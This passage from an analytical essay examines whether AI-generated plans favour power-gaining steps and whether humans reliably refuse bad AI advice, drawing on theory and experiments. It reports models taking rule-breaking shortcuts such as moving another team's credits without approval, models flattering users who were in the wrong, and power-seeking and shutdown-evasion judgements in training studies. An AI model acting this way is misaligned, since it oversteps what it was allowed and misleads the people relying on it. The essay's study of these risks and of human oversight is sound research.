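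But the town can't try an evacuation 50 times and keep the best result. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans like this, which people can judge only by living through them. The argument is strengthened further if the planner offers only what Armstrong called "seductive" plans, because the engineer would then probably catch fewer than 60% of the harmful ones.

She can sometimes turn one large trial into several small ones. Before opening the spillway fully, she could open it a little and ask the oracle how far the river should fall at the bridge within two hours. If the gauge reading doesn't match the forecast, she can close the spillway with most of the plan still undone. This catches mistakes that show up while she can still reverse the step. It would not catch a plan that matches every forecast until she floods the quarry and finds that this has poisoned the town's drinking water.

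## Whether good plans contain steps that gain power

Nobody could have told the flood engineer in advance to look for poison in a quarry. Other risks may be easier to anticipate, because plans for very different goals often share steps, such as raising money, getting access to accounts or making sure that nobody interferes. These steps are called instrumentally convergent subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal. If good plans tend to contain them, an oracle with no goals of its own could recommend that people gain power just because it answers their questions well.

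GPT-4's advice to Fall soon turned to investors and recruiting, which fits this pattern. A campaigner who asked how to save a rare frog could reasonably have received much the same advice.

### From agents to plans

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals, unless designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012, arguing that some aims would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Both were writing about agents, which would take such steps themselves.

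Rob Bensinger applied the argument to plans in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve something far beyond human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). He thinks pressing a button to carry out such a plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans that succeed at something so hard usually gather resources on a huge scale and remove potential threats. People are both a potential threat and a source of material. On this argument, the plan itself is dangerous, so having a person press the button doesn't make it safer.

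Some invented numbers show how selecting for success could have this effect. Let *q* be the share of all possible plans that involve gaining great power, and suppose that these plans are *r* times as likely to succeed as the others. Their share among successful plans is then

*qr* / (*qr* + 1 − *q*).

If *q* is 1% and power makes no difference to success, as when someone is choosing a domain name, the share stays at 1%. With the same *q*, the share rises to about 34% if power makes success 50 times as likely, and to 91% if it makes success 1,000 times as likely. The calculation doesn't include what the planner itself wants.

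The answer also depends on *q*, and a trained model doesn't pick plans at random. If learning from human writing made power-gaining plans a thousand times rarer to begin with, their share in the hardest case would be only about 1%. Bensinger doubts training will help this much. He expects current methods to produce something closer to random plans than to the plans of a civilisation of brilliant people. He also argues that a system can imitate people without thinking like them, just as a model of clouds doesn't have to be a cloud. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected that training favours simple solutions, so its products are not random samples, but was unsure how much this mattered. The objection doesn't settle how large *q* is, because simple plans are not necessarily harmless.

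### Three outcomes against one

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of the claim. A small example contains the main idea. Suppose that a founder can sign an exclusive contract with a retailer, which commits her company to one future, or take a bank loan, which leaves three others open: selling online, opening a shop or licensing her design. Someone who knows nothing about her goal might treat the values of the four futures as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each future is then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best one requires the loan is

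P(max(*X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₃) > *X*₄) = 3/4.

Turner and colleagues take any set of values and shuffle them among the outcomes, so the draws need not be independent. If the values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them to the founder's futures. The highest value falls in the loan branch in 18 of these and on the contract in the other 6. The theorem covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Roughly, if one branch contains a copy of the other's possible endings plus some extra ones, the larger branch is better under at least as many shuffles as the smaller one.

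Being switched off usually counts as a single ending with no way out, so for most goals it is better to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards make it better to escape the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position roughly as the best value an agent can reach from it, averaged over many goals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best of *n* outcomes is *n*/(*n* + 1). The loan, with three possible outcomes, therefore scores 0.75, and the contract, with one, scores 0.5. Averaged over all goals, the loan would be worth taking even with up to a one-in-three chance of leaving the founder with nothing, since 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5.

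So an oracle's recommendation of the loan is weak evidence about the oracle, because a perfectly disinterested Predictor would also rank the loan first for three-quarters of randomly chosen goals. Consequence-invariant training wouldn't change this, since the preference for the loan comes from the founder's options, not from anything the Predictor would gain. But the founder can't use the 3/4 figure to predict the advice she will get either. Once she has stated her goal, the oracle can compare the four futures directly, and if she mainly wants a steady income, the contract may be best.

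A step that gains more power can be the worse choice for most goals. Turner gives an example in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where one step has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of goals. Something similar would happen if the retailer dropped out and the founder could reach two of her three remaining futures faster without the loan. She would then need the loan only if the third future was the best.

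In 2023 Turner added a note to his forum post about the theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice.) He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. A system trained with a reward doesn't necessarily pursue that reward. His criticism applies less to a planning oracle that does search for the highest-scoring plan, though a language model answering the same question may not search this way.

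### How far the argument goes

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that artificial agents will seek power by default, but concludes that its predictive use is limited. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. Surviving and having more information or money often come close to meeting this condition. But most real choices open some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose.

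His proof applies to the founder's four futures. Suppose one consultant can rule out any future she names, leaving the other three equally likely. Another can raise the chance of any future she names to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| What the founder would accept | Chance of success if she rules one out | Chance of success if she promotes one |
|---|---|---|
| Any future except one | 100% | 83% |
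| Only one future | 33% | 50% |

How easy she is to please determines which consultant gives her more power. Tarsney concludes that the argument may have little predictive value in a world where many parties hold power and seeking more has serious drawbacks. It has more when someone has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. An oracle's plan for a general who could take over a country therefore deserves more suspicion than its plan for a lamp shop.

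Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that people often conflate claims of very different strength. Power might help with many goals even if few agents pursue it, and many agents might pursue it without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The founder has similar scruples, but her question to the oracle may mention only sales.

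He also objects to counting outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep but never leave. The theorem would then imply that most goals favour going there. Defenders could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, but if so, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do. The founder's example has the same weakness. If the retailer lets her paint its display in any of ten colours, the contract leads to 10 of the 13 outcomes, and most shuffles favour signing it. If the loan's three futures were always equally good, the loan's chance of being the better choice would fall from 3/4 to 1/2.

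Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about how any actual agent behaves by shuffling values. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her doesn't have that preference merely by luck. The objection is weaker for an oracle in one respect, because its goals come from the people who ask it questions, and they want different things. But nearly all of them share limits that random shuffling leaves out, such as not wanting anyone killed.

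Whether a model respects unstated limits depends on its training. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused. This is mildly reassuring, but few operators would miss such a step in a plan. They are more likely to miss a smaller harm, such as cancelling a stranger's place in a gym class.

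### Power for the user, the AI or its maker

A plan can give one person power without taking it from anyone else. In Tarsney's example, some friends ordering pizza would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, so each has complete power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

If the founder asks how to double her sales, the plan might include any of these steps.

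| Step | Who gains power | How it could help sales |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow $20,000 | The founder | She can pay for whatever she tries next |
| Let the AI place orders from her account | The AI | Orders go out at night |
| Move customer records to software sold by the AI's developer | The maker | The AI can read them there |

The convergence argument applies most directly to borrowing, because the plan serves the founder's goal and she keeps the money. It applies to giving the AI her account only if this would help her sales, which it easily could. For a similar reason, Armstrong expected AI-written plans to include asking the AI for more advice. The argument gives reason to expect steps that benefit the developer only where they happen to help the user. A developer could train its model to recommend the developer's products, but that would be ordinary commercial bias.

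These gains can also conflict. Once the AI places her orders, the founder can do more in a day, but she may find it harder to stop using the AI.

### What models recommend

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, used 100 prompts to ask 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists. In those lists, its highest position averaged 1.23, so it was usually first. Nearly every list of startups or fields of study included it, compared with 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody can say how often AI ought to appear. They also acknowledge that all their prompts asked for the best current options, wording that makes models recommend AI more often.

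The salary experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues has a clearer benchmark, because the models estimated the pay for 2,004 real jobs in the United States. On average, they overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. The researchers then swapped job titles within 495 pairs, keeping the occupation, location and industry the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. A student who relied on these estimates might choose an AI career and earn less than she expected.

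Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested advice more directly in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They first confirmed by two methods that five models had consistent preferences. The models then advised simulated users, whose priorities sometimes matched those preferences and sometimes conflicted with them. All five gave donation advice that matched their own preferences, without being told to. The preferences had little or no effect on how well the models did other work. On a question-answering test, two models were more accurate for the entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, while one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on complex agentic tasks. Good performance on tasks therefore doesn't show that a model's advice is neutral.

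Neither study shows that a model recommends gaining power as a subgoal. Training text could explain both results. People have written a great deal about AI as the industry of the future, and a model trained on this writing might favor AI whether or not that would help the person asking. Preferences about where to donate could also come from text, or from later training. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that pro-AI bias could also arise because developers tell models that they are AI assistants, or because developers train models to give answers that people like. Bias from any of these causes could still do harm if people follow the advice, especially if millions receive it.

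### Agents that took a shortcut

Experiments on agents come closer to testing for subgoals, because researchers can change whether a step is useful. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, a team was short of money for cloud services, and the agent could take credits from another team without the required approval.

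The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 66% of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless than if it would help, so they were responding at least partly to its usefulness.

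The models in this experiment acted as agents, and an adviser in the same position might behave differently. When the official procedure was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. An adviser could recommend the transfer or tell the operator that no permitted plan would work, but the experiment didn't test models as advisers.

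Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether training makes such behaviour more common. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. They gave the same 76 written scenarios to versions of the open model OLMo-3 from different stages of training. Many of the scenarios cast the model as an agent. A separate model judged whether the answers showed signs of behaviour such as deception or evading shutdown.

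The smaller of two OLMo-3 models had a power-seeking rate of 25.0% after training on example answers. The rate rose to 46.1% about 200 steps into RLVR, then fell to 11.8% by the end. The larger model's rate also fell, from 35.5% before RLVR to 22.4% at the end. The exact figures are unreliable, since a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of the smaller model's answers on average, and 55% at the peak. But they don't support the idea that more training of this kind steadily increases power-seeking. One possible reason is that extra money or influence doesn't help a model solve a mathematics problem. Training that rewards a model for business profits might have a different effect.

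### An experiment on advice

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied whether a step would help an agent, but neither advice study did this for the steps a model recommends. An experimenter could do so by giving many pairs of nearly identical cases to a model that only answers questions. In one pair, a founder wants to sell 500 lamps. In the first version, her supplier offers cheap parts online at night, so an AI with access to her account could save her money. In the second, the supplier takes orders only by telephone during office hours, so access to the account would be useless. Other pairs would concern very different goals, such as running a choir or protecting the frog.

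The experimenter would also vary whether the access went to the founder's assistant manager, the model under test, or an equally capable model from a rival company. The possible results, illustrated with invented rates, would support different explanations.

| How often the model recommends the access | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 60% when useful, 58% when useless | A habit, perhaps from training text |
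| 60% when useful, 5% when useless, whoever gains it | A subgoal that serves the user's goal |
| 60% for itself, 30% for the rival, equally useful | A preference for itself or its maker |

With 400 cases in each condition and rates around 30%, the standard error of a difference would be about 3 percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 10-point gap.

A model could still recommend account access mostly where it is useful just by imitating the ordinary business writing in its training text, which does the same. Some cases should therefore use invented resources, such as a permit whose effects are explained only in the prompt. If the model recommended collecting these permits for a dozen unrelated goals, but only when they helped, it would not just be repeating a familiar association.

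That result wouldn't be alarming by itself, since a good adviser should recommend useful resources. The most important cases would add a harm that the founder would care about but didn't mention. For example, the AI might be able to get the cheap parts only by cancelling a neighbouring shop's order. If models still recommended the access and didn't mention the harm to the neighbour, operators would have good reason to look closely at any step that gains power. If models dropped the step or described the harm, the result would support Thorstad's view that capable models can recognise when a goal doesn't justify every means of pursuing it.

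## Whether people use the power to refuse

An operator who notices a suspicious step in a plan can refuse to carry it out. This power is the main reason to think the person keeps some of the agency, but it makes no difference if the person never uses it. Fall disliked GPT-4's logo and used it anyway. For refusals to help, operators also have to reject bad suggestions more often than good ones. Someone who turned down one suggestion in five at random would carry out advice that was no better on average than the advice they received.

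People can refuse a machine's advice too rarely or too often. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the advice without checking it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events it failed to point out, and they followed its bad recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

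The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* as trusting an algorithm's opinion less than a person's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people were especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Laux and Ruschemeier leave open whether the two biases cancel each other out.

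### Following advice at home

Most experiments on advice end when the participant leaves the laboratory. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked people weeks later what they had done. Their trial at the UK AI Security Institute recruited 2,302 people, chosen to represent the British population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies.

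About 95% of the participants came back two to three weeks later. In the groups that had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control figure is high partly because the model gave tips about hobbies without being instructed to. Giving the model the participant's personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

People with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still said they had followed it. The researchers used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. They found no clear sign that people were more cautious when the stakes were higher, though most of the problems in the trial were fairly minor.

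Following good advice is sensible, so 76% shouldn't be read as a failure rate. Human reviewers judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter had replaced those messages before participants saw them. The participants therefore had very little advice that they clearly ought to have refused. The figures also come from the participants' own reports, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. People in the remaining quarter didn't necessarily reject the advice, since someone might have meant to take up jogging and forgotten.

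The trial shows that one short conversation can influence what people do for weeks, but it is less clear that this did them any good. After two to three weeks, the people who had received personal advice had no higher well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

### Deliberately wrong answers

To find out whether people refuse bad advice, researchers have to know which advice is bad. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, therefore used seven puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

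Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. Participants consulted it on about half the puzzles, and the table shows how often they then adopted its answer.

| Condition | Adopted correct answers | Adopted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
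|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Both errors appear in every row. In the first experiment, people accepted about four in five wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of the correct ones. With 30 seconds per puzzle, they rejected nearly a third of the correct answers, although some people may have run out of time. The last column shows how well people refused wrong answers rather than correct ones. In the timed condition, they adopted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, but the difference from the untimed condition could be due to chance.

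If a share *w* of an adviser's answers are wrong, and people adopt a share *A* of the wrong answers and *B* of the correct ones, then the share of wrong answers among those they adopt is

*wA* / (*wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*).

Suppose that 10% of the answers are wrong. At the refusal rates from the first experiment, 8.7% of the answers people carried out would still be wrong. With the bonus and feedback, this would fall to 6.5%. For the flood engineer, who rejected 60% of harmful plans and 10% of good ones, it would be 4.7%, but her figures were invented. Real operators might do worse if rarer mistakes made them check less carefully.

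Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The term is a little strong for some of these cases. People with no assistant solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so many of those who adopted a wrong answer would probably have reached the same one alone. A better measure of the harm is the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% when people had access to the assistant and it was wrong. When it was right, they solved 71.0%.

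Deferring can also be reasonable, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge, when the adviser is usually better than the person. The participants could not have known that their assistant had been sabotaged. But the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. An operator who feels surer after consulting an oracle has less reason to check its advice.

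Participants refused more selectively when they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and accepted slightly more of the correct ones. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% of those they had to solve without it.

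A founder who spends $10 testing an advertisement gets similar feedback, so reporting results can improve the operator's judgement as well as the oracle's next answer. The flood engineer gets no such feedback before she has to decide on an evacuation. The experiment also changed pay and feedback together, so it doesn't show which helped.

Shaw and Nave draw a much larger conclusion, that AI is now a third system of human thought. Wharton (2026), the business school where both work, reports their view that AI influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Results from seven puzzles can't establish that, but they show that people can be free to refuse an AI's answers and still judge poorly when to do so.

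### Advice the user already wanted

In the cases so far, the machine suggested something and the person had to decide whether to accept it. A flattering system raises a different problem, because it presents what the user already wants as advice. Someone who has already decided not to apologise is unlikely to reject an answer that says there is nothing to apologise for.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in March 2026), tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told the poster otherwise in 51% of cases. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that across the Reddit posts and more general requests for advice, the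 models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and a model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Half talked to a version designed to flatter, and the rest to one designed not to. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right. They were about half a point less willing to make amends, but they trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

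These results show whether people intended to apologize, not whether they did. Both groups talked to an AI, so part of the gap may come from the less flattering version persuading people to make amends. That version mentioned the other person and their point of view more often. Still, people in the full study judged the two versions equally objective, which suggests they would have had trouble noticing what to discount.

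The power to refuse can protect an operator from a machine's mistakes, but not from the operator's own mistakes when the machine's answer supports them. The person is easily described as the agent in such a case, since both the goal and the decision are their own, but people often ask for advice because they suspect they might be wrong.

### Messages sent word for word

To see how often people hand over personal decisions outside experiments, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic employed two of the four researchers. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. One model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of *disempowerment potential*:

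- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets the AI make or carry out decisions that depend on the user's values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

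Some of the relationship conversations closely resemble HustleGPT. Users asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the time to send them. The users appeared to send the messages with little or no change, then returned for the next instruction. Users pushed back less often than they accepted, but they pushed back more often here than when they asked for moral verdicts.

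The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, and some wrote afterwards that the message they had sent "wasn't me". Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they did not yet regret what they had done.

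The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always go back and tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has four levels, so a "mild" from one and a "moderate" from the other count as agreement. Relying on an AI isn't always a loss, either. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when people who have GPS can no longer navigate by the stars.

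Users tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of approving ratings than average. Approval fell well below average once users showed signs of having acted against their values. A company that trains its models on immediate ratings could therefore reward advice that people later regret. However, when the researchers tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers in training, its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged such advice much.

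### What the law asks of the person

The European Union's AI Act relies on human refusal as a safeguard. European Commission's *Article 14*, an official page with the current text, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in education or credit scoring. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must enable the people who oversee them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do;
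- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. The law allows exceptions for police and border work.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Someone who asks a chatbot about a break-up would normally fall outside these rules.

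Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce the bias itself. A provider might conclude that a warning on the screen is enough. They argue for a stricter reading, because the Act also says that oversight must be effective. They add that the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, mostly controls the workload, training and working conditions that contribute to the bias. The Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but that duty doesn't mention automation bias.

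Proving a violation would also be hard. One mistaken approval doesn't show bias, since a careful person can make the same mistake. For many decisions, nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts would have to rely on experts, who might check whether an overseer had approved cases too quickly to have read them.

Ben Green made a more basic criticism in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He took the evidence to suggest that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and argued that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. Shaw and Nave's results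 support the demand for evidence, since participants were all free to override the assistant but still accepted most of its wrong answers.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Uber's 2018 crash is an obvious candidate, because criminal liability fell on a driver whom the software had warned only 0.2 seconds before the impact. But the driver had been looking down, so the software was not the only reason the driver lacked control.

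Fall had plenty of time to reject the logo, and nobody would have punished him for it. An employee whose manager expects 200 approvals an hour has the same formal power to refuse but can hardly use it. It would be unfair to treat both as the agent just because each could have said no. A warning about automation bias could even hurt the employee if the company later cites it as proof that the employee knew the risk.

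### Advice that makes refusal easier

Another approach is to change the advice. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft rules that a developer could include in a model's instructions. When a decision is unusually important, the AI should say so and ask whether the user is making it too quickly, alone or with too little information. It should point out options the user has missed and biases that anyone in the same position might have. It may raise considerations the user didn't ask about, but only openly, with a phrase such as "One thing that I'll flag separately". It should state any disagreement briefly and then usually help anyway, because the decision belongs to the user.

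In one of Forethought's examples, an OpenAI executive is about to enter a meeting where several teams will compete for computing power. In the ideal response, the AI first asks whether a meeting is the right way to make such an important decision. The executive says there is no time for anything else, so the AI recommends giving more computing power to the AI safety team, and admits that its reasons include the benefit to society as well as to the company. When the executive dismisses the safety team's concerns and asks how to justify giving the team very little, the AI objects once and then helps draft an honest explanation.

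This would give an operator a better basis for refusing a recommendation, since it would come with reasons and alternatives. But users may find the questions annoying or preachy, so Forethought would save most of them for high-stakes decisions.

The only test so far is informal. In a project that took a couple of days, the author wrote ideal answers and compared them with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models often gave a detailed analysis when the author would have preferred them to question how the user was making the decision. The author calls the conclusions very tentative, and the comparison doesn't show that anyone would decide better with the ideal answers.

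Evidence from other studies is mixed. In the British trial, instructing GPT-4o to be more safety-oriented had no clear effect on how often people followed its advice. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical. But people in their experiments rated the less flattering answers as lower in quality, even though those answers left them more willing to repair a relationship.

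A proper test of Forethought's rules would give people a mixture of good and bad advice, as Shaw and Nave did, and use the rules with only half the people. It would have to count both how often people followed bad advice and how often they rejected good advice. If rejections of good and bad advice rose equally, the rules would have made people warier without improving their judgement.

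## How the operator's part shrinks when the asking is automated

Better advice can help people refuse well only while there is still someone who can refuse. Companies have reasons to remove that person, because reading each answer takes time and the person sometimes makes the result worse. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky's idea that AI should stay a tool, Gwern Branwen (2016) argued that competition will therefore push people out of the loop. One half of the argument is about economics and the other is about learning.

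### The price of a minute's delay

The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time and the machine's part becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions. However fast the program's own part becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast as before, a limit that a rival with no person in the loop doesn't have.

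The person also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose a model takes nine minutes to write some code and a programmer takes one minute to approve it. Removing the programmer saves a tenth of the time. If a later model writes the code in 54 seconds, the same minute is more than half of the total, and removing the programmer more than doubles the output. Gwern adds that a company might then accept a replacement that was worse than the person in other ways.

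Software companies have already run into this. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes human review as the next bottleneck now that AI has sped up the writing. A French article, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reports a study in which the time saved writing code was lost in review. Reviews took 49% longer, and the number of requests for review nearly doubled. A manager who sees those figures can hire more reviewers or, more cheaply, ask for less review.

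Gwern also argues that people eventually make the results less accurate. In centaur chess, by Gwern's account, human-computer teams increasingly lost after about 2007 because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. That date may be too early, since these teams were still winning plenty of games in 2014, but the trend is not in dispute. Gwern's other example is flying, where human error causes most accidents. This evidence is weaker because accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

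### Choosing what to learn from

The learning half of the argument is that an agent will also become more intelligent than a tool, because it can choose its own data. Suppose a glue fails above some temperature, and a system has to find which of 1,000 settings is the limit. If it chooses each test itself, it can find the limit in ten tests by repeatedly trying the middle setting and discarding half the range. If it instead gets ten results from randomly chosen settings, about 167 settings will still be possible on average.

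Gwern gives a short proof that an agent never has to do worse than a tool. An agent can always stop acting and just answer questions, so it does as well as the tool where actions are useless and better where they help. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when to stop, which the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking evidently lacked.

I think this half of the argument proves less than Gwern wants. A person could run the ten glue tests on the system's instructions, much as scientists ran Robin's experiments, and the system would learn just as much. It would only take longer, which is the economic argument again. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside the system, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to keep computing. No person could usefully approve those one at a time, but the user of a tool that made them would still decide what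 to do with the answer.

### What holds people in place

Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow or even stop the change, though the pressure for it will remain. A company might resist for fear of a loss like that of the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost it about $440 million in some 45 minutes in 2012. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no high-speed trading firm could keep many people in its loops and stay profitable, but a firm that has watched a rival lose that much may prefer a slower program. Liability is another reason to resist, because a hospital that lets software prescribe by itself has no doctor to share the blame. Some customers also trust a person's signature more.

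These forces can keep a person in the process without preserving the work that person did. Gwern mentions signs that the pace of American drone operations was turning the people who oversaw them into rubber stamps, even while the Pentagon promised to keep a human involved in the decision. A law that requires "a human in the loop" may protect only one or two of the nine jobs an operator can do.

### From a wire to a scaffold

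In programming, operators have handed over their tasks one by one. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a habit he called "vibe coding" in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. Karpathy spoke his requests aloud to a coding assistant, accepted every change and no longer read the *diffs*, which show what has changed. Of error messages he wrote, "I just copy paste them in with no comment". If the model couldn't fix a bug, he asked for random changes until it went away.

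Karpathy copied error messages from one window to another and added nothing to them. He still decided what to build and noticed when a sidebar had too much padding, and he recommended the method only for throwaway weekend projects. Willison has tried to keep the term "vibe coding" to this narrow meaning, and says that someone who has reviewed, tested and understood all the code is using the model as a typing assistant. Karpathy replied to him in March 2025 that he rarely worked entirely this way himself and more often still looked at the code.

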